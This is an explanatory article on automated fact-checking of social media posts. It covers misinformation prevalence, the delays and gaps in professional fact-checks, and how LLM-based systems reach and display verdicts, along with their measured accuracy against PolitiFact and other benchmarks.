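# Automated fact-checking on social media: warning users about false claims

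## What is an automatic warning about false claims, and why build one?

An automatic warning about a false claim is a notice that software places beside a social media post it judges to contain a false claim. The notice may call the claim false or disputed, or supply missing context. Software has helped with fact-checking for years, mostly by applying professional fact-checkers' judgements to large numbers of similar posts. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can read, search and write, can now make the judgement themselves within minutes, for about ten cents or less.

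### From a false post to a warning

A claim is a statement of fact that evidence could show to be true or false, such as the statement that essential oils are a proven cure for cancer. Fact-checkers found that claim among posts from October 2025 while working on Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), a survey of six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. A post may contain several claims or none. The survey labels posts "unverifiable" when they give a fact-checker nothing to test, such as a YouTube video in which someone talks about Slovak law purely from personal experience.

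When people do the checking, someone first has to notice the post, and an editor decides whether it is worth checking. A fact-checker then works out exactly what the post claims, looks for clinical trials, and reaches a verdict on the claim, such as true, false or unverifiable. The fact-checker's organisation publishes an article, and if it works with the platform, the platform adds a warning label, a notice shown with the post that its claim is false, disputed or missing context. The whole process usually takes days.

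Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest scheme of this type. In its third-party fact-checking programme, professionals at outside organisations rated posts, and software applied their verdicts to matching items. These organisations published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and the software applied such verdicts to about 180 million items over the year, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation there.

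In the fully automated version, a program reads the post when it appears and picks out the sentence about essential oils. It passes that sentence to a claim-veracity classifier, software that takes a claim, with or without retrieved evidence, and returns a verdict. The classifier is now usually an LLM, and it can search for trials and earlier fact-checks before it answers. If the verdict is "false" and the software's confidence passes a threshold the operator has set, a label appears, perhaps with a sentence of explanation and a link. No person needs to have looked at the post. Because software can examine every post, an editor no longer has to decide which claims are worth the time to check. Instead, the operator decides how high the confidence must be before a reader sees a warning.

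Pictures and videos need checking only where a claim depends on them. In October 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined a clip that users had shared with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. It found that the clip was made with an AI tool and had circulated since 2025 (*AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine*, 2026). A warning on such a clip has to address what users claimed about Ukraine when they shared it, because the explosion alone doesn't show any connection to Ukraine.

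A correct warning may still not help readers tell true from false. Researchers often measure this ability as discernment, the gap between how much people believe (or share) true items and false ones. Suppose readers believe 70% of true posts and 40% of false ones, a gap of 30 points. If labels lower both figures by 20 points, people become more suspicious, but discernment stays at 30 points. If labels halve belief in the false posts and don't change belief in the true ones, discernment rises to 50 points.

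### Where the warning appears

A reader can install a browser plugin that checks pages as they load and marks doubtful claims. The reader chooses whose verdicts to see, and the plugin can work on every site, but only people who want such a tool will install it.

A reader who doubts a post can instead ask a chatbot and get the warning as a reply. This helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask, and the replies vary in accuracy. When Full Fact (2026) tested several AI models on fake content and false claims then in circulation, multiple models answered with misinformation, both before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject.

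The platform itself can show a label to everyone who sees the post. The best-known current example is Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write notes on posts, other users rate them, and a scoring rule called a bridging algorithm favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Wack, Warren and Alam report in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) that YouTube, Meta and TikTok have since announced or launched similar systems. AI programs now propose some of the notes on X. Meta adopted its version after ending third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

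The three places differ in who a mistake harms. A wrong verdict in a plugin misleads a person who chose to use it, while the same verdict on a platform label reaches the post's whole audience and also affects the author, who never agreed to the check.

### The argument from volume, speed and coverage

The case for letting software reach the verdict has four premises:

1. False claims are numerous.
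2. Most of a false claim's spread comes early.
3. Professional fact-checkers reach few false claims, and few of the people who saw them.
4. Warning labels reduce belief and sharing among people who see them.

If all four hold, many people see false claims without a warning that would have helped them, and software that checks every post within minutes could provide one. The software would also have to be right often enough, which nothing in the list establishes.

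The European survey is the most careful recent measurement of the volume of misinformation. Science Feedback and its partners used keywords to collect about 3.3 million posts on five topics: the Russia–Ukraine war, climate, health, migration and national politics. They sampled 500 posts per platform and country, weighting by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then classified each post. The prevalence of misinformation, measured as the share of false or misleading posts among all those rated false, credible or unverifiable, was 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. Health accounted for about 43% of the misinformation.

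These percentages cover posts about contested subjects, not whole feeds. Half of the keywords were also terms common in misleading posts, such as "vaccine side effects" or "climate scam", which probably raises the figures. But the figures also understate the problem, because they leave out posts the fact-checkers classed as "borderline", which feed a misleading story without an outright falsehood. One such post on X insinuated that Jews and Ukrainians secretly control the Polish government. Adding borderline and abusive posts raises the figure for X from 11% to 32%. A classifier that tests claims would be little help with most of these additional posts.

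Generative AI is adding to the supply of false claims. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity suspected AI had played a part in the content behind four of its fact checks from November 2024 and at least 27 from October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI-generated material made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked. These counts depend on what editors choose to check, so they are a poor guide to how much AI-generated material appears in a feed. Many of the fakes also look fairly harmless. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantively false impression, but only 46 had a substantial potential to cause or contribute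 to a specific harm.

The most careful measurement of how quickly fact-checks appear comes from the 2022 US midterm elections. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, took 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that a group of academic organisations had logged on Twitter as they arose, and searched for fact-checks of each one. Because they started from the rumours rather than from fact-checkers' archives, they could also count the rumours that fact-checkers had missed. Where a fact-check existed, the first one came a median of four days after the rumour appeared and three days after it peaked, by which point users had already made 79% of the posts. For about a third of the checked rumours, the first fact-check took more than a week.

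Fact-checkers also addressed only 63 of the 135 rumours, or 47%. Whether they checked one depended heavily on the type of claim and little on how fast the rumour spread. They checked all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting, which often rest on first-person stories that are hard to disprove. The fact-checks seldom reached the people who had seen the rumours. Posts linking to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the conversation about the checked rumours, and left-leaning users wrote 80% of the posts that linked to fact-checks of right-leaning rumours. Wack and colleagues think fact-checking should do best in an American election, since no country has more fact-checking organisations.

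A label on the post solves the problem of reach, because people see it without anyone having to share it. Volunteers have not solved the other two problems, coverage and speed. Among posts on X for which someone proposed a note, only 13.55% ever showed one publicly over a four-year period, and a helpful note took 26 hours on average to appear, according to figures Wack and colleagues cite in *The Laziness of the Crowd*. Matching software of the kind Meta used greatly extends the reach of each fact-check, but it can only repeat a verdict that a person has already reached. It could not have helped with the 72 election rumours that went unchecked, or with the others in their first days. This is the main reason to automate the verdict as well as its distribution, provided that labels work when people see them, as most of the research reviewed in *The Laziness of the Crowd* suggests.

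### Community notes for everything

The most ambitious version of the idea is "community notes for everything", proposed in *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. It would show a small card of context beside a questionable claim anywhere on the internet. AI systems would write the note, with a longer sourced report behind it. A classifier would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find the note helpful, taking into account who reads that site, and the card would appear only if the prediction was favourable. Readers' actual reactions would be used to check the predictions.

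This classifier has a different target from one that returns a plain verdict. It could hold back a correct note that half the audience would reject, and it could approve a note on a misleading post even if every sentence in the post is accurate.

Forethought roughly estimates that checking a tweet costs $0.01 to $0.10, assuming that an LLM writes about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) while deciding whether a note is necessary and drafting it. Spread over 10,000 readers, even the higher figure is a thousandth of a cent each. Repeating the check for every reader would multiply the cost, which favours systems that check a post once and show everyone the result. Forethought expects adoption to be harder than the engineering, because the tools do the most good when many people have them, but most people will not go looking for them. It suggests building the notes into platforms and browsers that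 people already use, or equipping experts who pass on what they learn.

The larger hope is that easier checking will make the people who post more honest. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* suggests that it might bring about "an equilibrium which rewards honesty". Forethought compares honesty to corruption, in that a society can settle into a good pattern or a bad one. In a high-honesty equilibrium, people expect public statements to be true and think suspicious ones are worth investigating, so honesty is usually the best policy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is unremarkable and goes largely unpunished, so people lie more.

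A simple formula fits Forethought's reasoning, though Forethought doesn't give one. Suppose an author gains G from a false claim, has probability p of being exposed, and suffers a loss L if exposed. Lying benefits the author as long as G is greater than p × L. Cheap fact-checking raises p but doesn't by itself raise L. Where audiences don't care about a lie, L stays near zero, and even certain exposure doesn't deter lying.

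At present G looks large. Science Feedback found that accounts on X that repeatedly posted misinformation drew about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following. On YouTube, they drew about eleven times as much. About 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to earn money from the platform, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. Warnings could shrink these rewards if they drove audiences or advertisers away. They would do less against anonymous accounts, which have little reputation to lose, and Forethought's description of the honest equilibrium makes an exception for them. The whole prediction is still a conjecture. Forethought says it could "at least conceivably" happen, and warns that AI could also make matters much worse.

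### How much misinformation people see

Most people may see too little misinformation for warnings to matter much to them. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe who seek such material out. Around the 2016 US presidential election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Exposure can be low even when raw totals are large. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election, but they made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Some researchers disagree with the conclusion. Scientific American noted that the same issue of *Nature* carried a commentary calling online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy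 than people think.

Newer evidence comes from inside Meta. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, measured what all active US adults on the two platforms saw from pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. For the median Facebook user it was 1.1% of the feed. About 53 million accounts, 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of it. How small the problem looks depends a good deal on what the researchers count and what they divide by:

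| Source | What counts as misinformation | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback | Posts that fact-checkers judged false or misleading | Widely viewed Facebook posts on five contested topics, four EU countries, 2025 | 15% |
| Budak and colleagues | Pages on untrustworthy websites | Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| UTS | Anything from repeat offenders | Everything the median US adult saw on Facebook, 2020 | 1.1% |
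| Budak and colleagues | Fake news websites | Americans' whole media diet, television included | 0.1% |

The figures are compatible. If one post in ten in a Facebook feed were about the five contested topics, and 15% of those were false, those false posts would make up 1.5% of the feed.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment, removing posts by the repeat offenders from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users for three months around the 2020 election. Exposure fell by about 70%, but the researchers detected no change in how polarised people were, how much they trusted the media, how far they believed false claims or how well they distinguished them from true ones, even among those who had seen the most.

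The result is weaker than it sounds. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, and everything they missed counted as trustworthy. Yet the UTS commentary cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, while Meta was already suppressing falsehoods for everyone through 63 emergency measures. The data also predate the surge in AI fakes and the end of Meta's US fact-checking programme.

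Evidence that misinformation reaches a broad public is not strong either. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) classifies 8% of users in Twitter data beginning in March 2020 as creators of fake news and the other 92% as consumers. But the method puts every account in one group or the other, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how much fake news those users saw.

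This doubt reduces the likely benefit to a typical reader, who would see few warnings, mostly on posts that would have had little effect anyway. It does not affect the premises about speed and coverage. The null result from 2020 does not apply directly to warnings, because people can learn whether a claim is true from a label but not from a post's absence from their feed. Still, it makes a large shift in public belief hard to promise. Most of the benefit would have to come from rare claims that can do serious harm, such as a fake cancer cure, or from the heaviest consumers. For the most exposed 2.5% of US Facebook users, nearly six million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Budak and colleagues also want platforms to be held accountable for exposure at this extreme.

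People who seek such material out are unlikely to install a plugin against it or ask a chatbot whether it is true. Of the three kinds of warning, a label from the platform is the only one they would see without looking for it. The label would also appear in everyone else's feeds, where true posts far outnumber false ones, so the software would have many more chances to flag something wrongly.

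## How does software judge whether a claim is true?

Most systems check a post in about six steps, and a mistake at any step can put a warning on a true post or leave a false one unmarked. The steps have barely changed since researchers outlined them in 2014, but the way software gathers evidence and reaches a verdict has changed twice. Many early programs judged a post by its wording or source. Later ones compared the claim with a retrieved passage. Current ones are LLM agents, which choose their own searches, read the results and decide what to do next.

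### One claim through six steps

The differences are clearest when a claim is accurate as stated but misleading. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014), which introduced the task to language-software researchers, gives an example from George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister. When official figures ran up to the second quarter of 2013, he said, "Real household disposable income is rising." Income had grown in the latest quarter, so Osborne was arguably right. But it had fallen 0.1% over the latest two quarters, and the latest four quarters were worse than the four before them, though 2012, the last full calendar year, was better than 2011. Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the claim half true.

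Suppose someone repeats it the next day, before Channel 4 has written anything: "So much for the doom-mongers. Real household disposable income is rising." A system that made no mistakes would handle the post like this:

| Step | Input | Output | Result for this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find claims | The post | Sentences that evidence could test | Keeps the second sentence, drops the first |
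| 2. Choose claims | Those sentences | A shortlist | Keeps it, as a much-repeated claim about the economy |
| 3. Match | A shortlisted claim | An existing fact-check, or none | None |
| 4. Retrieve evidence | The claim, its speaker, date and place | Passages from sources | UK income figures for several periods |
| 5. Decide | The claim and the passages | A verdict, usually with a confidence score | Accurate for the latest quarter, but misleading |
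| 6. Explain | The claim, passages and verdict | A short text with links | "Income rose last quarter but fell over the past four quarters compared with the previous four" |

For the first step, an early system called ClaimBuster sorted sentences into non-factual, factual but unimportant, and factual and check-worthy, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024). The software also has to add any context needed to understand the claim on its own. The income sentence names no country or date, so a program that searches for it without adding "UK" and "2013" may well return American figures.

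Choosing which claims to check mattered most when people did all the checking. In ClaimBuster's first live test, on a Republican presidential debate in August 2015, the program ranked 1,393 sentences. Poynter (2015) reported that the top 250 included 27 of the 38 sentences that professional fact-checkers had chosen, though someone still had to read all 250 to find them.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes how matching works in a plugin with more than 140,000 users. One of the plugin's services compares the first 100 characters of a text with a database of debunked claims, and the plugin shows any match that scores above 40. Matching misses new claims, and it can also go wrong on claims whose truth changes over time. If someone wrote the income sentence in a later year, it would match Channel 4's article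 perfectly, but the verdict would be out of date.

*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes systems that write the explanation before the verdict, after it, together with it or independently of it. An explanation written after the verdict will be consistent with it, even when the verdict is wrong. Some programs now write much more than a sentence or two, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) presents one that drafts a whole fact-checking article around a given verdict.

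### Judging from wording and source

In the mid-2010s, full automation looked close. Poynter reported in 2016 that Full Fact thought practical tools were months away and would need relatively little money. ClaimBuster became the first end-to-end system in 2017. *REMOD* (2021) describes ClaimBuster's five parts, which monitored television captions, Twitter accounts and websites; picked out claims; looked for existing fact-checks; turned each claim into questions for Google and the Wolfram Alpha answer engine; and compiled a report. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) describes Squash, a system built at Duke University that transcribed live debates and matched what the speakers said to earlier fact-checks.

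Finding and reading evidence was the hard part, and many researchers left it out. They trained classifiers on labeled statements or articles and hoped the programs would learn to recognize false ones. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites an analysis in which only 31% of research papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

The browser plugin that Paschalides, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Check-It*, built is a good example of the design. It combined four signals:

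- whether the article's website was on a list of known fake news sites;
- whether the article resembled one that fact-checkers had already debunked;
- a falsity score for the Twitter account that posted it, which rose if the account shared links to listed sites or retweeted others who did;
- the output of a neural network that read the style of the headline and text.

The network scored above 99% on a collection of millions of articles, but nobody had checked the articles one by one. Each was labelled fake or credible according to whether its website was on a list of fake or credible sites, so the network could score well by recognising the house style of certain websites. The score is therefore weak evidence that the network could tell a true article from a false one on the same site.

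A classifier that relies on words handles new topics badly, because it learns which words appeared in false articles during its training period. One trained in 2019 had no examples containing "COVID-19 vaccine", and so no basis for judging a claim about it. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) described word-based classification as impractical for this reason, because the topics in the news change so often and so drastically. It presented style as a more promising basis for a quick first screen, since authors presumably have little control over how they write. That assumption no longer holds up well, because anyone can now ask an LLM to rewrite a false story in the style of a news agency.

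Vlachos and Riedel pointed out in 2014 that a statement does not contain the knowledge of the world needed to judge it, a more basic problem that would affect even a classifier that had seen every topic. A program that reads only the words must give the same words the same verdict every time, but "Real household disposable income is rising" can be true in one quarter and false in the next. The program would probably accept that sentence in any year, because it sounds like an official statistic and a finance minister said it. It might flag the same claim if it appeared in capitals on an obscure blog.

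A claim's wording and source are still useful hints. Milner and colleagues' plugin marks persuasion techniques, subjective sentences and unreliable domains, and the journalist using it decides whether the claim is true.

### Comparing a claim with retrieved text

The second design became standard with the dataset introduced in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by taking sentences from Wikipedia and altering many of them, whether by paraphrasing, negating, swapping one name for another, or making the claim broader or narrower. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified their choice. For example, confirming the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in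 the USA requires two Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one giving the county's population rank.

Thorne and colleagues built a program with three parts. The first found the Wikipedia pages that shared the most distinctive words with the claim, the second picked the most similar sentences from those pages, and the third, a classifier, decided whether the sentences supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Claims labelled "not enough info" had no evidence attached, so the researchers trained the classifier by pairing these claims with sentences from a related page, or from anywhere in Wikipedia, as examples of text that neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

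These labels describe how a claim relates to a text, which isn't quite the same as whether the claim is true. For example, annotators were supposed to answer "not enough info" for "Shakira is Canadian" when the text called her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. But comparing claims with sources lets the software handle a topic it has never seen, provided the sources cover it, and the verdict changes when the sources do.

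The verdict on the income claim depends on which sentence the program retrieves. It answers "supported" if it finds "income grew in the second quarter", but "refuted" if it finds the comparison of the latest four quarters with the previous four. Each answer is a fair reading of the retrieved passage. "Not enough info" would also be wrong, because there is plenty of information. FEVER's scheme has no label for a claim that the evidence both supports and undercuts.

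*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. One of its four labels, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", includes "technically true claims that mislead by excluding important context". The evidence for each claim consists of about 2.6 questions on average, with answers sourced from the web. One annotator wrote the questions and answers and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, had to reach the same verdict, and the researchers dropped claims on which repeated attempts failed. The idea of asking questions goes back to 2014, when Vlachos and Riedel proposed that software should extract a statement, construct questions about it, find the answers and use them to reach a verdict. At the time, nobody knew how to automate the construction of the questions.

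### Agents that search, read and revise

LLMs can write the questions. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes a typical loop, in which an LLM agent plans search queries, reads the results, adds what it has learned to a running record and decides whether to search again. When it has enough evidence, it gives a verdict with a justification. Other agents have more tools. The one in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can go through up to eight rounds, searching the web or academic papers, or running code if the claim depends on a calculation.

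Chen and colleagues turned the published guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse into instruction files that the agent consults as it works. The instructions changed what the agent searched for. When testing the claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the US, an agent without the instructions found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for soldiers, and labelled the evidence conflicting. With the instructions, it looked for official statements and the federal rules, found that vaccination policy belongs mainly to state and local governments, and correctly answered "refuted". With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the instructions raised the time per check from 43 to 51 seconds and the cost from one cent to about seven. A smaller model with the instructions did better than GPT-4o without them, and cost less than half a cent per check.

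The instructions also made the agent too strict. When asked whether 52% of Nigerians live in cities, the agent without them found estimates of 53–54% and accepted the claim. The agent with them required a statistic for the exact year, didn't find one, and answered that there was not enough information.

Researchers disagree about what limits these agents. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) attributes the problem to retrieval. Its agent either commits to a verdict or asks for another search, and on a small sample of AVeriTeC claims it was right 48% of the time, against 87% when the researchers gave the same model the correct evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes by checking 293 claims twice. With small stores of relevant passages, one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of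 the 228 claims that had any, and the remaining errors came mostly from how the software used it. With full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy dropped by 17 to 29 points, and letting the software plan further searches did not recover the lost accuracy. So retrieval matters a great deal when evidence is scattered, but searching longer does not reliably fix the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues used a fairly small model, and the best current models probably make better use of the evidence they find.

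An agent should be well suited to checking the income claim, because it can try to identify which period Osborne meant, look up the others and detect that they disagree. But it can still fail if it splits the claim into parts and checks each one separately. *CAAFC* (2026) gives a very similar example from British politics: Keir Starmer's claim that living standards fell under the previous government and left people worse off. Gemma, an open LLM from Google, split this in two, found that falling GDP per person supported both halves, and rated the claim true. Full Fact had pointed out that it was unclear which period or measure of living standards Starmer meant, an ambiguity that was in neither half.

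### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

All three designs do best on old claims, because once a professional has published a refutation, an agent only has to find it. On a rumour's first day, when a warning would be most useful, no refutation has been published yet.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, use the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines to show why counter-evidence may be missing. No reputable source had written that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because there was no reason to until someone made the claim. Fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

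This turned out to be the usual situation. Glockner and colleagues went through 75 false claims from the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes to see how the professionals had refuted them:

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Attacked the reasoning or source material behind it | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
| Traced it to a source with no credibility, such as satire | 14 |
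| Pointed out that no trusted evidence supported it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

FEVER trained software to handle claims like those in the second row. Its false claims are mostly altered versions of true sentences, so Wikipedia often contains text that contradicts them. For the 49 claims in the first and third rows, the checker had to know what the claim was based on. Glockner and colleagues describe this as a circular problem. The shark claim doesn't mention squalene, so a program that searches for the claim's words won't find the evidence about squalene unless it has already identified squalene as the likely source of the mistake.

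Agents can investigate a claim by asking why anyone would believe it, tracing it to an earlier post, or looking for facts that could not hold if it were true. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, ran an agent overnight on 82 photo posts from X. One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game San Andreas. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Neither source mentions the picture, but together they rule out the story. Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, thinks few people could match this work. However, Caulfield does not report how many mistakes the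 agent made, and writes that a person still has to validate the results.

Software also needs a rule for claims on which a search finds no evidence, even indirect. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) allows the verdict "refute" when a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate a claim. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely the search would be to find support if the claim were true. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that searches find support for true claims with probability d and never for false ones. After an empty search, the probability that the claim is true is (1 − d)/(2 − d). For an established scientific finding, d might be 0.9, and the probability falls from 50% to 9%. For something that happened an hour ago in one polling station, d might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 47%.

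This reasoning fits one of Chen and colleagues' successes, in which the agent checked a post claiming that Amy Coney Barrett made a rude remark at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. The agent found no primary source for the words and answered "refuted". That inference was reasonable because the hearing was on the public record, but it would have been a guess if the post had been about a private conversation.

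Test results can hide all this, because the evidence in many datasets includes fact-checks written after the claim. Glockner and colleagues found that models trained on one large dataset had learned to rely on this leaked evidence. Newer tests are designed to prevent this. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to use only sources that predated the claim, though about 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset still came from fact-checking sites. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), an LLM deletes every sentence in a fact-checking article that reveals the verdict, and the rest serves as evidence. The remaining text still comes from a professional's research, which isn't available to software checking a new rumour.

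### From a score to a warning

The idea of showing a label only above a confidence threshold goes back to a rule that Chow proposed in 1957 for programs that read printed characters. Under this rule, a program gives its most likely answer if the probability of that answer is high enough, and otherwise declines to answer. A platform declines by showing no label. The right threshold depends on how common false claims are and how much harm a mistaken warning does.

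When someone asks a chatbot about a claim, it has to reply even if no verdict passes the threshold. If it found no good evidence, the honest reply is "unverifiable". A platform could also show "unverifiable" on a post, but most readers would take that as a warning, so the platform needs to decide separately whether to show it.

*Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system of the same name that rates claims on a single scale. A user pastes in a claim, and an LLM searches the web if it judges that necessary. It then gives the claim a reliability score from 0% (false) to 100% (true) and explains the score. The user also sees the sources and their credibility ratings, and gets a recommendation to share the claim only if the score is above 60%. The scale is easy to read, but a score of 50% could mean that the LLM found nothing, that good sources disagree,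 or that the claim is half true. For the income claim, it would mean half true, but the user could learn that only from the explanation.

Some systems add rules that check the LLM's answer before anyone sees it. Pavlíček and colleagues' program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program changes the answer to "not enough information". One claim in their tests said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the two didn't match, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was still wrong. In the tests with easy evidence, the program's basic single-search version gave that answer to 34 claims that should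 have been marked "supported" or "refuted". It had complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those, the model itself had declined to decide on 15, and the rules had overturned a firm verdict on the other 18.

This may be a good tradeoff for a system that issues warnings. Giving no verdict on the Labor Day post leaves readers no worse off, while confidently endorsing it would have misled them.

Confidence thresholds help least with misleading claims, because the software can be very confident in a verdict that leaves out half the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave LLMs claims from AVeriTeC labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", along with the evidence for both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.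 A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel marked 28 of the 150 claims "supported" or "refuted", and four other recent models did so for between 21% and 48%, although Xu had instructed them not to. Nobody has independently confirmed that all 150 labels are right, so the true rates are uncertain. But when Xu asked in a fresh session whether the evidence was substantially two-sided, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had marked "supported" or "refuted", so they could often recognise a conflict that hadn't changed their verdict.

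If an agent treats the income claim like this, a high threshold won't help. If the verdict is "supported" at 0.96, readers see no label, and if it is "refuted" at 0.96, they see a "false" label on an arguably accurate sentence. A note giving the figures for the other periods would serve readers better, but the system can offer one only if its operator has included "misleading" among the possible verdicts and the software uses it.

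## How often is the software right, and is that enough?

In recent tests, the best LLMs with web search agreed with professional fact-checkers on about three quarters of claims, and on more than nine in ten when researchers also gave them the relevant fact-checks. That is useful to a reader who asks about one post and then looks at the sources, but it is not enough for automatic labels across a whole feed, where true claims far outnumber false ones. If 2% of claims were false, a program that was right about 90% of false claims and 90% of true ones would be wrong in about five of every six warnings.

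### Scores against professional verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 LLMs on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model saw a claim and the name of whoever made it. It then chose one of PolitiFact's six grades, which run from "true" to "pants on fire", or answered that it did not have enough information. The researchers repeated the test with curated context, which meant giving each model the six most similar items from a database of summarised PolitiFact articles. Five of the models matched PolitiFact's grade on this share of 6,137 claims:

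| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 27% | 86% |
| o1, a reasoning model, no search | 42% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 61% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with search | 77% | 92% |

The curated scores are less impressive than they look because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the six for 98% of claims. A model mostly had to recognise the matching claim and copy the answer. That is a good way to handle an old rumour that has come back, but the scores are little evidence of how well a model would handle a new one. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news and warn that performance there may be worse.

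In another respect the test was too harsh, because it counted confusing "false" with "pants on fire" as a mistake, though either grade would justify the same warning. Given the summaries, GPT-4o with search identified 95% of the "true" claims and 98% of the "false" ones, but only 64% of the "pants on fire" ones. It probably rated most of the rest "false". The models tested are also old, and current ones are much stronger.

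A single accuracy figure can hide a strong leaning towards one verdict. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate posts on X by how misleading they were. On PolitiFact claims, the model recognised 92.3% of the false ones but only 52.2% of the true ones. Those rates would give 72% accuracy on an even mix of true and false claims, and 88% on a mix that was 90% false.

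Recent claims make a better test, because less has been written about them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. The questions covered 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", when in fact Russia had shelled it. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

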